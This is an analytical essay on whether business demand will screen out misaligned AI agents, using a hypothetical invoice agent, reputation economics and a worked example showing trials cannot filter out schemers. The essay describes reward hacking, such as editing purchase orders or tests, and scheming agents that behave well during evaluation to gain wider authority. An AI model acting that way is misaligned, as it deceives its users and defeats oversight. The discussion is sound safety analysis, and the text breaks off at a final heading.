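# Will business customers keep misaligned AI off the market? Reliability, trust and the demand for AI agents

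## How businesses buy AI agents, and what reliability and alignment mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, using tools to do things like edit files or send payments. Businesses now pay for agents to do work that employees used to do. Some of those agents may be misaligned, meaning they are trying to do something other than what their user and developer intend. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Would a business use a misaligned agent, knowingly or unknowingly?

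Some people argue that dangerously misaligned AI will not spread far. On this view, businesses will not hand work to systems they cannot trust, so AI companies profit from aligning their systems. One reply is that a business can observe only how well a system performs, and a misaligned system may perform very well. Another is that competition pushes firms to accept less reliable systems than they would like.

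If business customers keep misaligned AI off the market, they already provide some of the protection that people otherwise expect from laws and developers' self-restraint. If they don't, their purchases could fund the spread of systems that harm them, and perhaps harm people who never bought anything.

### An agent in the accounts department

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 40,000 supplier invoices a year and wants an agent to process them. The agent reads the supplier, amount and bank account from each emailed invoice. It then looks up the purchase order, which records what the firm agreed to buy and at what price, and the delivery note, which records what arrived. If the three documents agree, the agent enters the invoice in the accounts and schedules the payment. If they don't, it writes to the supplier or passes the case to a clerk.

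Older invoice software follows fixed rules and stops when it encounters something its programmers did not foresee. An agent chooses its own next step, so it can handle a corrected invoice that a supplier has sent with the old number on it. To do this, it needs a mailbox, a login to the accounting system and some authority to make payments. Developers sell general-purpose agents of this kind. Anthropic describes its office agent, Claude Cowork, as "autonomously reading files, navigating applications, and executing multi-step workflows" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

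Official surveys count AI of every kind, so their figures are roughly an upper limit on the use of agents. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6% of businesses in the US Census Bureau's survey for September 21 to October 4, 2026 had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% the November before. The share is higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six latest rounds of the same survey and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. The survey question covers any business function and lists voice recognition as an example of AI, so a business that makes only minor use of AI can answer "yes".

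Developers' revenue is a better measure of how much work businesses are handing over, although it also mixes agents with chatbots. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Spending is uneven. Anthropic has 11,900 customers above $100,000, but Rijo notes that enterprise-plan users who do not write code average under $75 a month. Businesses probably rely on agents most for programming, and most accounts departments do not yet let an agent pay their bills.

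### From trial to renewal

The wholesaler may never deal with a developer. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Software companies also build their own products on developers' models. So the firm selling the invoice agent may itself be a customer and know little more about the model than the wholesaler does.

The purchase starts with a trial. The head of accounts payable (the team that pays suppliers) picks one or two products and runs each on 500 old invoices whose correct answers the team already knows. She can see accuracy, speed and price. The IT department can read the seller's security documents and see which systems the agent needs to access. Neither can see how the developer trained the model. The trial also involves no real payments, so it doesn't show them how the agent behaves when it moves money.

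Suppose the agent gets all 500 right. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Here that limit is 0.6%, which still allows for 240 bad payments a year.

The next stage is limited use on live invoices, with a clerk approving every payment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this having a human in the loop, meaning that people review and approve actions before the system executes them. The finance director decides whether to start this stage, and the clerk decides whether to approve each payment. The clerk can compare the invoice, the order and the agent's proposal side by side, which is a better view than anyone else in the company gets. But the clerk mostly sees what the agent puts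 forward. Any emails it sent or deleted along the way are in a log that somebody would have to read separately, and few people check a proposal carefully after two thousand correct ones.

If the clerk rarely has to correct the agent's work, the finance director lets it pay invoices under $5,000 without approval, and later perhaps larger ones. She then relies on the correction rate from the supervised months, complaints from unpaid suppliers, and the internal auditors, who check a sample of payments afterward.

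The reliability threshold for a task is the lowest success rate at which the buyer will let the agent do it. In a simple version, the agent saves an amount s on each invoice and a mistake costs L. If we ignore the mistakes that clerks also make, the agent is worth using when its success rate is at least 1 − s/L. If it saves $4 an invoice and a typical mistake costs $200 to put right, the threshold is 98%, and the trial was enough to show that the agent meets it. A mistake in changing a supplier's bank details, however, can send $20,000 to a fraudster. With the same $4 saving, the threshold for that task rises to 99.98%, and by the rule of thumb the firm would need 15,000 cases without an error before it could be confident that the agent meets it. A sensible buyer therefore grants autonomy task by task, and gathering enough evidence takes longest for the tasks where mistakes cost the most.

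After a year, the finance director and the purchasing department decide whether to renew or cancel. They know the fee, the hours saved, the mistakes discovered and what rival sellers are offering. But the agent may no longer run on the model they tried out, in which case a good record partly reflects the old model's performance. Rijo identifies a related risk to customers in Anthropic's filing, which is that models may be retired after customers have built workflows on them.

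### Reliable and aligned are different things

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user intends under the conditions of use. Bengio and colleagues define it similarly, but refer to the conditions for which the system was designed. The difference matters for an agent that receives invoices of a kind its designers did not anticipate.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system is trying to do and what its developer and user intend. "Trying" here refers to the results that the system's behavior steers toward, and doesn't imply that the system has feelings about them. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms", and they allow that the humans might be a community or a whole society. The narrower definition is more useful for a question about buyers, but it counts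 an agent that faithfully helps its owner cheat a supplier as aligned with its user.

One form of misalignment is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task-setter did not intend. Developers train models partly by scoring their attempts and reinforcing whatever scores well, and sometimes a shortcut scores as well as doing the task properly. A coding agent might alter a test so that a broken program passes it. The invoice agent, told to reduce the number of invoices that don't match their purchase orders, might edit the purchase orders.

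Scheming, which some researchers call deceptive alignment, means behaving well while tested or watched in order to pursue a different goal later. A scheming invoice agent would pay suppliers correctly throughout the trial and the supervised months because a clean record leads to wider payment rights. Reward hacking needs no long-range plan, and it often leaves traces that an auditor can find, such as a purchase order with a suspicious edit date. A skilled schemer leaves nothing for an auditor to find while the buyer is evaluating it.

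Since reliability and alignment can come apart, there are four cases:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The agent pays the right suppliers the right amounts and sends doubtful invoices to a clerk. | The agent is trying to pay correctly, but it misreads decimal points and pays some invoices twice. |
| **Misaligned** | The agent pays every invoice correctly because a good record brings wider payment rights, which it will later use for a different goal. | The agent edits purchase orders until they match the invoices. The firm overpays, and the month-end accounts show it. |

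Nobody disputes that businesses want AI agents that are both reliable and aligned, and few dispute that they dislike unreliable ones, though how much unreliability they will tolerate is a separate question. A firm whose agent overpays suppliers can drop it without knowing whether it deliberately altered purchase orders or misread decimal points. The disagreement is about agents that are reliable but misaligned, because nothing in the firm's accounts would give it a reason to cancel them.

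Judged over its whole working life, an agent that diverts money in its third year is not reliable. But the finance director has to decide at the end of the first year, and the reliability she can measure is the agent's record so far. In a less dramatic case, an agent could pay every invoice correctly for as long as the firm uses it and also copy suppliers' bank details to somewhere they should not go. The payment accuracy shown on the finance director's screen would stay at 100%.

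A better objection is that reliable but misaligned agents may be rare, because the work that makes an agent reliable might also tend to make it aligned. Whether it does is an empirical question for technical research.

### What a buyer can check

Economists classify goods by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can check before paying, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer learns only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality a buyer can judge only long after use or not at all. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) uses newspapers as an example of experience goods, since one has to read a newspaper to know whether it was worth reading. Its examples of credence goods are medicines and car repairs. After a repair,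 the driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

Most products have qualities of more than one kind, and an agent has qualities of every kind. Its price and the list of accounting systems it works with are search qualities. Its error rate is mainly an experience quality. The wholesaler gets a rough idea of it in advance from the trial and a much better one from the supervised months, and only the rare and expensive errors stay hidden for long.

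The agent's motives are a credence quality, and a longer trial reveals less about them than one might expect. The 3/n rule of thumb above works only if the invoices in the trial are a fair sample of what comes later. For an agent that misreads decimal points, they probably are. But a scheming agent behaves differently once the stakes or the supervision change, so its trial is not a fair sample of its later behavior, whether it includes 500 clean payments or 15,000. The agent has to be able to tell the situations apart to do this, and there is some evidence that models can. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. That is far from showing that any product on sale is scheming, but it does mean that good behavior in a trial is weaker evidence about motives than about error rates.

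People buy credence goods, such as car repairs and pills, even though they can't test the quality themselves. Labels and disclosure can help by turning a credence quality into one that the buyer can look up before paying, as *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* points out. A mechanic usually knows whether the car needed the part, so the customer's problem is getting an honest answer. The developer of an AI agent, however, may not know what its model is trying to do, even though it has far more to go on than the wholesaler does, including the training records and the results of its own tests.

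## The case that businesses will refuse AI they cannot trust

People who expect the market to keep out badly misaligned AI think an agent's hidden motives matter less than they seem to. Businesses have always relied on people and machines whose inner workings they could not see. They give a new worker or machine small jobs first, watch the results and hand over bigger jobs later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and organizations stay in control of it. More and more human work would consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because "poorly controlled AI will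 be too error prone to make business sense".

### Small jobs first

Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example against the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, in which an AI is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a system would have to do well at a series of less important jobs before it could get access to those resources, and that one without common sense would fail at those jobs.

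This works well for the invoice agent that edits purchase orders to match invoices. The firm would probably catch the edits while the agent was still limited to invoices under $5,000, and would not raise the limit.

Promoting an agent for its good record works less well if the agent is scheming, because such an agent has plenty of common sense and would pass the early jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor know this, and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that AI can help to detect deception, that developers can examine a model's internals, and that safeguards outside the model would limit the damage. These are reasons for hope, but developers would do most of the detection, and a buyer who relies on an agent's record contributes little to it.

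They are also skeptical of relying on alignment. They expect businesses to insist on control: audits, monitoring, minimal access rights, reversible actions and automatic cut-offs. They have little faith in requiring a person to approve every action, because they think that either the person will stop really checking or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor. So their prediction could come true even if many firms use misaligned agents within tight limits. This is a weaker claim than saying that misaligned AI will stay off the market, and I think it is easier to defend.

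Customers can be slow to filter out unreliable AI, as happened in hospitals. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the treatment for sepsis to predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to explain why organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, but the tool's faults came to light only after hospitals had adopted it.

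### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as evidence that safer companies are more successful. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo was the most cautious about deployment and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes, lost its license and was about to shut down when they wrote the essay. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave its case open. They believe that the differences in safety caused the differences in success.

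They may well be right, although four companies is a small sample. But the cause they stress in Cruise's case is the loss of its license, which was a regulator's decision. Passengers might have abandoned Cruise anyway, but we can't tell from this episode. A car crash is also more visible than most failures, and it is usually clear which company's car was involved.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point by comparing cars with social media. People have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular product, and researchers still disagree about the effects. Companies therefore had less reason to make their feeds safe, and competition from TikTok pushed them to rely more on recommendations. They predict that some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media.

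It also lists industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Customers could not easily judge safety, and the companies did not bear the full cost of accidents until regulation made them. Two further exceptions concern AI directly. A company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and even a small company's agent might escape and copy itself. The essay does not cover military AI. These exceptions cover much of what concerns people who worry about catastrophic misalignment.

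### Safety as something to sell

If buyers refuse systems they can't trust, developers should be able to make money by earning trust. In *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), Haydn Belfield argued that they were already doing so. Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote just after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work and reported that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual responses.

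In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because it made racist remarks. Meta later withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days because it invented academic papers. Belfield concluded that safety work was in developers' own interest, because a company can't earn money from a model it has had to take down.

"Safety" here includes factual accuracy, which is a matter of reliability, and refusing dangerous requests, which protects the public and the developer's reputation but may not matter to a firm that only wants its invoices paid. Neither of OpenAI's figures measures whether a model behaves well only while someone is watching. Companies also do not always withdraw a product that embarrasses them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him, Microsoft limited the number of messages in a conversation.

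Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Want to win the AGI race?*, made the more ambitious claim that the main obstacle to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be the developer's inability to show that it was aligned. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If a model proposes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow, human supervisors can't tell good behavior from bad, and training that depends on their judgment stops working. Aschenbrenner thought companies wouldn't use such a model throughout the economy without being sure that it would obey the law. He concluded that even a developer that cared only about winning should invest heavily in alignment.

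Much of the pressure in Aschenbrenner's account comes from people other than customers. He expected governments, journalists, employees and company boards to react to advanced AI as they had to covid, with little interest at first and then drastic measures within weeks. He admitted that the response would be clumsy and might not work. But he argued that if doubts about alignment blocked deployment in even half of possible futures, a convincing solution would be worth a great deal of money.

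Two terms help separate the parts of this argument that depend on customers from those that don't. An alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to align a system. An alignment windfall is work that helps with alignment and also raises profits within a few months. The standard example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. It makes a model less likely to produce offensive or dangerous answers, and customers find the model more useful.

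The AI research assistant Elicit is another example. It breaks a research question into small steps that a user can check, and researchers who stake their reputations on the results will pay for that. Customers give developers no such reason to look for a hidden goal that would appear only in situations unlike any the product has encountered. The market will probably fund alignment windfalls, at least those that developers know about, but alignment taxes will need another source of funding.

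In an interview published by Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, said that safety is good for business because businesses are risk averse and don't want a model that makes things up or behaves unpredictably. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business.

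But Daniela Amodei also told the Stanford audience that a conflict had appeared over timing. Anthropic was then holding back a new class of model, called Mythos, because of what it might do in cyberwarfare. Customers wanted it anyway, so demand favored an earlier release and the restraint came from the seller. Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a podcast that the company's safety work makes its commercial pressure "even harder", as Fortune (2026) reports. His remark suggests that not all safety work pays for itself.

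Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reached a similar view, though he does not sell AI. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (available on openparliament.ca), he called the supposed conflict between safety and adoption an industry talking point. He said the main barrier to adoption is that people don't trust AI systems or understand how they work, and he recommended tools built and tested for specific purposes.

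He also wanted an independent body to test systems before they go on sale, and his diagnosis helps to explain why. Buyers who distrust AI in general will turn down trustworthy products along with the rest, so a developer that has made a trustworthy one needs a way to prove it.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Businesses give an agent important work only after it has done less important work well. (Reliability)
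2. An agent that pursues something other than what its user intends will do some of that earlier work badly, and the user will notice. (Alignment)
3. Users who notice will cancel, and other customers will hear about it. (Reliability)
4. Developers lose more from this than they save by cutting back on safety work. (Reliability)
5. The work that prevents such failures also makes an agent's goals match what its developer and user intend. (Alignment)

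If all of this is true, dangerously misaligned agents won't get important jobs, and developers will profit from making aligned ones. The paperclip robot example supports the claim that misaligned agents do their early work badly, but only for clumsy agents. The reliability premises have more support, including some arithmetic and a well-developed economic theory.

### Twenty steps in a row

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor considered the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between being able to do something and doing it dependably, a major barrier to useful agents. Small failure rates matter so much for agents because they compound over the steps of a task. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ruins the task, then an n-step task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

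Suppose the wholesaler wants its agent to settle disputes with suppliers, and each dispute takes 20 steps, such as finding the contract, checking three deliveries and writing to the supplier. Handing a dispute to the agent saves $40 of a clerk's time, but fixing a botched one costs $100. The average gain from delegating a dispute is $40 minus $100 times the chance of failure.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Average gain per dispute | Longest task with at least an even chance of success |
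|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −$24 | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | $22 | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | $38 | 692 steps |

The firm would lose money by using an agent that is right 95% of the time. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer. A buyer would pay a lot for that, since the work most worth delegating tends to be long. High stakes raise the required reliability further. Changing a supplier's bank details had a reliability threshold of 99.98%, and if that job took 20 steps, the agent could fail on only about one step in 100,000.

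Agents often complete more real tasks than the formula predicts, partly because they can check their work and try again. If a check catches nine out of ten errors, and the agent repeats each failed step until it passes, an agent with 95% success per step completes about 90% of its 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a contract, for example, gets several steps wrong in one dispute and then handles the next dispute perfectly. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more tasks free of mistakes.

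The arithmetic gives developers a strong reason to improve reliability, and buyers a strong reason to wait until they do. But it doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. A firm could get more reliability from a better-aligned model, a more capable one or a good checking program, and a scheming agent that never failed a task would get the top score.

### What a good name is worth

Long before AI agents existed, economists studied why a seller would keep its quality up once customers had signed. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market with no courts to enforce contracts and sellers who place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but afterward they tell one another everything, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all its future sales.

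This is not enough to keep sellers honest. If competition has driven the price down to the cost of production, a seller makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing by giving them up, so it will deliver a worse product at the price of a good one. Klein and Leffler showed that buyers must pay a premium large enough to make the future profits worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise found that high-quality goods must sell above cost, and described the premium as also repaying sellers for building their reputation.

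A simplified version of the condition is that a seller keeps quality up if

q × m/r > s

where q is the chance that customers notice the cheating, m is the yearly profit from a good name, r is the interest rate and s is the saving from cheating. Dividing m by r gives the present value of receiving m every year forever. Suppose a good name brings a developer $10 million a year, the interest rate is 10%, and skimping on safety work would save $30 million. The good name is worth $100 million. If customers are certain to notice (q = 1), the developer stands to lose $100 million to save $30 million, and it does the work. If the chance is only one in ten, the expected loss is $10 million and it skimps. The break-even point is q = 0.3.

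A developer can "cheat" without lying. One that skips some alignment research may not know whether its model is worse as a result, but it has the same incentive to cheat as a developer that lies.

The strongest point in the market's favor here is that q can be high even when each customer is unlikely to notice a fault. Suppose each buyer has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a fault, independently of the others, and tells everyone. With 1,000 buyers, the chance that at least one discovers it is 63%, and about 360 buyers are enough to pass the break-even point. A developer with thousands of business customers has many who could discover a fault. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that reputation can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly after use, because better firms lose fewer customers to dissatisfaction and attract more new customers by word of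 mouth.

This depends on some customers being dissatisfied. If an agent's hidden goal has no effect that buyers could observe, none of them will discover it, however many there are.

Reputation also works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay, as Shapiro (1982) showed in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*. The delay matters more when developers replace their models often.

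Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know who made what they bought. If they don't, one bad product hurts every firm in the industry, and no single firm has much reason to prevent it. If the wholesaler bought its agent through a software company, it might respond to a bad experience by blaming that company or giving up on AI agents altogether. The developer would then bear only part of the loss its carelessness caused.

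### Competition between misaligned providers

A recent theoretical result suggests that buyers might do well even if no aligned system is for sale. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user, Alice, who must choose an action without knowing some relevant facts. Several AI providers know more than she does, but each has its own goals and wants to steer her choice.

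Their key assumption is that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to Alice's. Write u(a, y) for the value to Alice of action a when the facts are y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

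where ε is a small error. No single provider needs to share Alice's goals.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults medical AI models funded by drug companies. Each model scores drugs by how well they help the patient recover, but adds a bonus for its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies and the bonus is 0.2. Whichever drug the doctor picks, one model adds the bonus and the other doesn't, so the average bonus is always 0.1. Adding the same amount to every drug's score doesn't change their ranking, so the average of the two biased models ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

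Collina and colleagues then consider a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing its behavior alone. If one provider switched to behaving like a perfectly aligned one, Alice would do at least as well as with an aligned provider, since she could ignore the rest. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their goals doesn't rise either. That average is nearly the same as Alice's own goal, so the switch can't help her much. She was therefore already doing at most 2ε worse than she would with an aligned provider. The proof requires that the outcome be the same whichever provider switches, which holds if an aligned provider could tell Alice enough to identify her best action.

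In another version, Alice evaluates every provider, picks the one that serves her best and deals only with it. This is close to how the wholesaler buys an agent. Collina and colleagues show that Alice again does about as well as she would with an aligned provider.

If the result carried over to real markets, buyers would not need to refuse misaligned AI, because competition would make it serve them. But competition would protect only the buyer, since harm to anyone else counts only to the extent that Alice cares about it.

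The assumption about goals also excludes some of the most worrying cases. Suppose the best treatment is sometimes no drug. Both drug companies' models have the same bias against that option, and averaging them doesn't remove it. With the bonuses above, the smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the guarantee allows Alice to lose up to 0.1. If every developer's training method produced agents that seek wider access than their users intend, no mix of those agents would match the user's goals.

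Collina and colleagues tested how often a mix does better than its parts. In one experiment, they had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that stood in for a human's moral views. They then repeated this with up to 100 rewordings of the prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best mix of these matched the original judgments substantially better than any single one did. They found the same with movie ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. These results support the assumption for differences of opinion and random errors in alignment. The case is different for agents that conceal a goal, because the theory assumes Alice knows how each provider's model will respond before she decides how to use it, while the wholesaler would have only the results of its trial.

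## The case that businesses reward performance, whatever the motives behind it

People who doubt that the market will keep out misaligned AI point out that a customer who cancels an agent is reacting to something it did. Businesses pay for work that looks right when they check it, so developers earn money from agents that produce such work. An agent's aims affect sales only if they change the work in a way that some customer can see.

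### Appearing to do what users want

In March 2023, a commenter named Akash replied to Leopold Aschenbrenner's post about winning the AGI race. Akash agreed that safety matters for developers' profits, but thought commercial pressure would produce a system that "appears to do what users want". Such a system might not do what they want, or might stop doing so as it became more powerful. Akash expected companies to work hard to avoid another embarrassment like the Bing chatbot's threats, but to have much less commercial reason to study deception.

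Research that customers will pay for is the least likely to be underfunded. Akash also worried that if safety advocates keep telling developers they must solve alignment to sell their products, developers might come to treat "good enough to sell" as the standard for "aligned".

Another commenter pointed out that Aschenbrenner wasn't relying on customers alone, and that tests by governments or industry bodies might catch problems that ordinary customers would miss. That may be true, but the commenter is conceding that customers would miss them.

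A third commenter thought that fairly basic training would probably stop even a much more capable model from breaking the law, because such methods get better at preventing whatever people can measure well. The commenter saw only about a 25% chance that obvious failures would force developers to solve the harder problem of supervising systems more capable than they are, and gave roughly even odds that alignment would be what holds back deployment. Those even odds are high enough to support Aschenbrenner's commercial argument, but they also leave a large chance that a developer could sell a powerful system without solving alignment.

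### How ordinary safety work could leave motives unknown

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives the fullest explanation of why a system would appear to do what users want without really doing it, which Akash's comment doesn't explain. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex. Magma gives Alex a wide range of tasks and trains it on the scores that people give the results. Alex becomes a capable planner and learns a lot about how its training works, including the habits and blind spots of the people who score it.

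The people who score a model's work sometimes make mistakes. An answer that agrees with a scorer's false belief scores higher than a true one, and hiding a flaw the scorer can't see scores higher than admitting it. In such cases, an honest model scores lower than one that works out what the scorers will reward, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game".

Magma responds by hiring more careful scorers, asking Alex to explain its choices, and setting up situations that might lead Alex to lie and penalizing the lies. In the scenario in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, AI companies similarly provoke harmful or evasive answers in order to train them away. Alex behaves better after each of Magma's measures and eventually passes every safety test Magma can devise.

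But a model playing the training game would also pass. If Magma removed every situation in which deceit raises a model's score, an honest model would score just as well as one playing the game. If a few such situations remained, the model playing the game would score better. Some people have suggested to Cotra that training might favor honesty anyway, because it is a simpler or more natural strategy for a model to learn. She was not persuaded, but for the case where the two strategies score equally, she offers only her sense that the training game is more likely.

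Cotra thinks this ordinary safety work would fix most of the faults that make a model hard to sell, such as prejudiced remarks, encouragement of self-harm, or deleting a customer's entire codebase. Magma could therefore care about safety, do a lot of work on it, and release Alex in good conscience. Cotra assumed that Magma takes no special precautions against an AI takeover and keeps building more powerful models, but she did not predict that real companies would do the same. Her scenario shows how much safety a developer might achieve through the work that customers pay for. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* raises a similar doubt about OpenAI and Anthropic, questioning whether their methods suit catastrophic risks when both companies have to sell products.

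Customer complaints could have the same effect as Magma's penalties. Suppose the wholesaler catches its agent editing purchase orders and tells the developer, who trains the next version not to. If the next version leaves purchase orders alone, it may have stopped trying to get a good score by cheating, or it may have learned that customers check purchase orders.

### Why a good record is hard to interpret

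Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, calls this the Lance Armstrong problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had run the most sophisticated doping program the sport had seen. If a developer sees less deception after changing how it trains a model, the model may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky notes that the third outcome could still be useful. If businesses audited their agents often enough, an agent that behaved well whenever it might get caught would behave well most of the time.

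He contrasts AI safety with car safety. A crash test gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash, and a fault in the steering wheel will probably show up on quiet roads before anyone drives in heavy traffic. The argument that businesses will start agents on small jobs and work up to bigger ones assumes that agents' faults will also show up on the small jobs.

Karnofsky also compares the problem to that of King Lear, whose daughters flattered him while he was deciding how to divide his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. An agent might behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and behave differently once they can't. Nobody can safely test for this by giving the agent real power.

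Volkswagen programmed some diesel engines to switch on their full emissions controls only in laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Drivers had little reason to notice, since the cars drove well and most of the pollution harmed other people. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on the road and examine the device that recognized the tests. A developer may not be able to test and examine an AI model in the same way.

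He also borrows Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who want to please the child in the short run, and some are schemers who want the money. All three will try to do well in the trial.

A wholesaler buying an invoice agent is in a better position than the eight-year-old in the analogy. The head of accounts payable knows more about invoices than the child knows about running a company, so she can spot a sycophantic agent that tells her the books balance when they don't. The analogy fits better when the agent knows more than the person checking it, as when it writes software for a firm with no programmers.

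### Three hundred clean tests

A hypothetical example shows what a trial can and can't do. The wholesaler gives each of 1,000 candidate agents 300 tasks and rejects any agent that fails even one. Of the 1,000 agents, 600 are aligned and never fail, 300 are aligned but fail 1% of tasks at random, and 100 are scheming and pass every test because passing gets them deployed.

An agent that fails 1% of tasks has a 99% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing all 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. About 15 of the 300 unreliable agents therefore pass every test, as do all the sound agents and all the schemers.

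| | Before testing | After 100 clean tests | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 600 (60%) | 600 (74%) | 600 (84%) | 600 (86%) |
| Unreliable | 300 (30%) | 110 (14%) | 15 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| Scheming | 100 (10%) | 100 (12%) | 100 (14%) | 100 (14%) |

The trial has cut the wholesaler's chance of choosing a bad agent from 40% to 16%. But the schemers' share of the agents has risen from 10% to 14%, because the group is now smaller. Schemers made up a quarter of the bad agents before the trial, and they make up seven eighths of them now.

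More tests would barely help. A test can distinguish sound agents from schemers only if one kind is more likely to pass than the other, and here both always pass. There were six sound agents for every schemer at the start, and there will still be six after a million clean tests.

The 3/n rule of thumb from earlier, known as the rule of three, comes from the same arithmetic. An agent with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing a clean record, set

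(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

This holds only under conditions like those of the test, so it doesn't rule out any behavior by a schemer once it has broad authority to make payments and little supervision.

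A buyer who understood all this might still sign the contract. At $4 an invoice, the agent saves the wholesaler $160,000 a year. If there is a 14% chance that the agent is scheming, the expected loss exceeds one year's savings only if a scheming agent would cost the firm more than about $1.1 million. The owners usually can't lose more than the firm is worth, so if the agent could do $50 million of damage to other people, they would leave most of that out of their calculation.

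### Lemons

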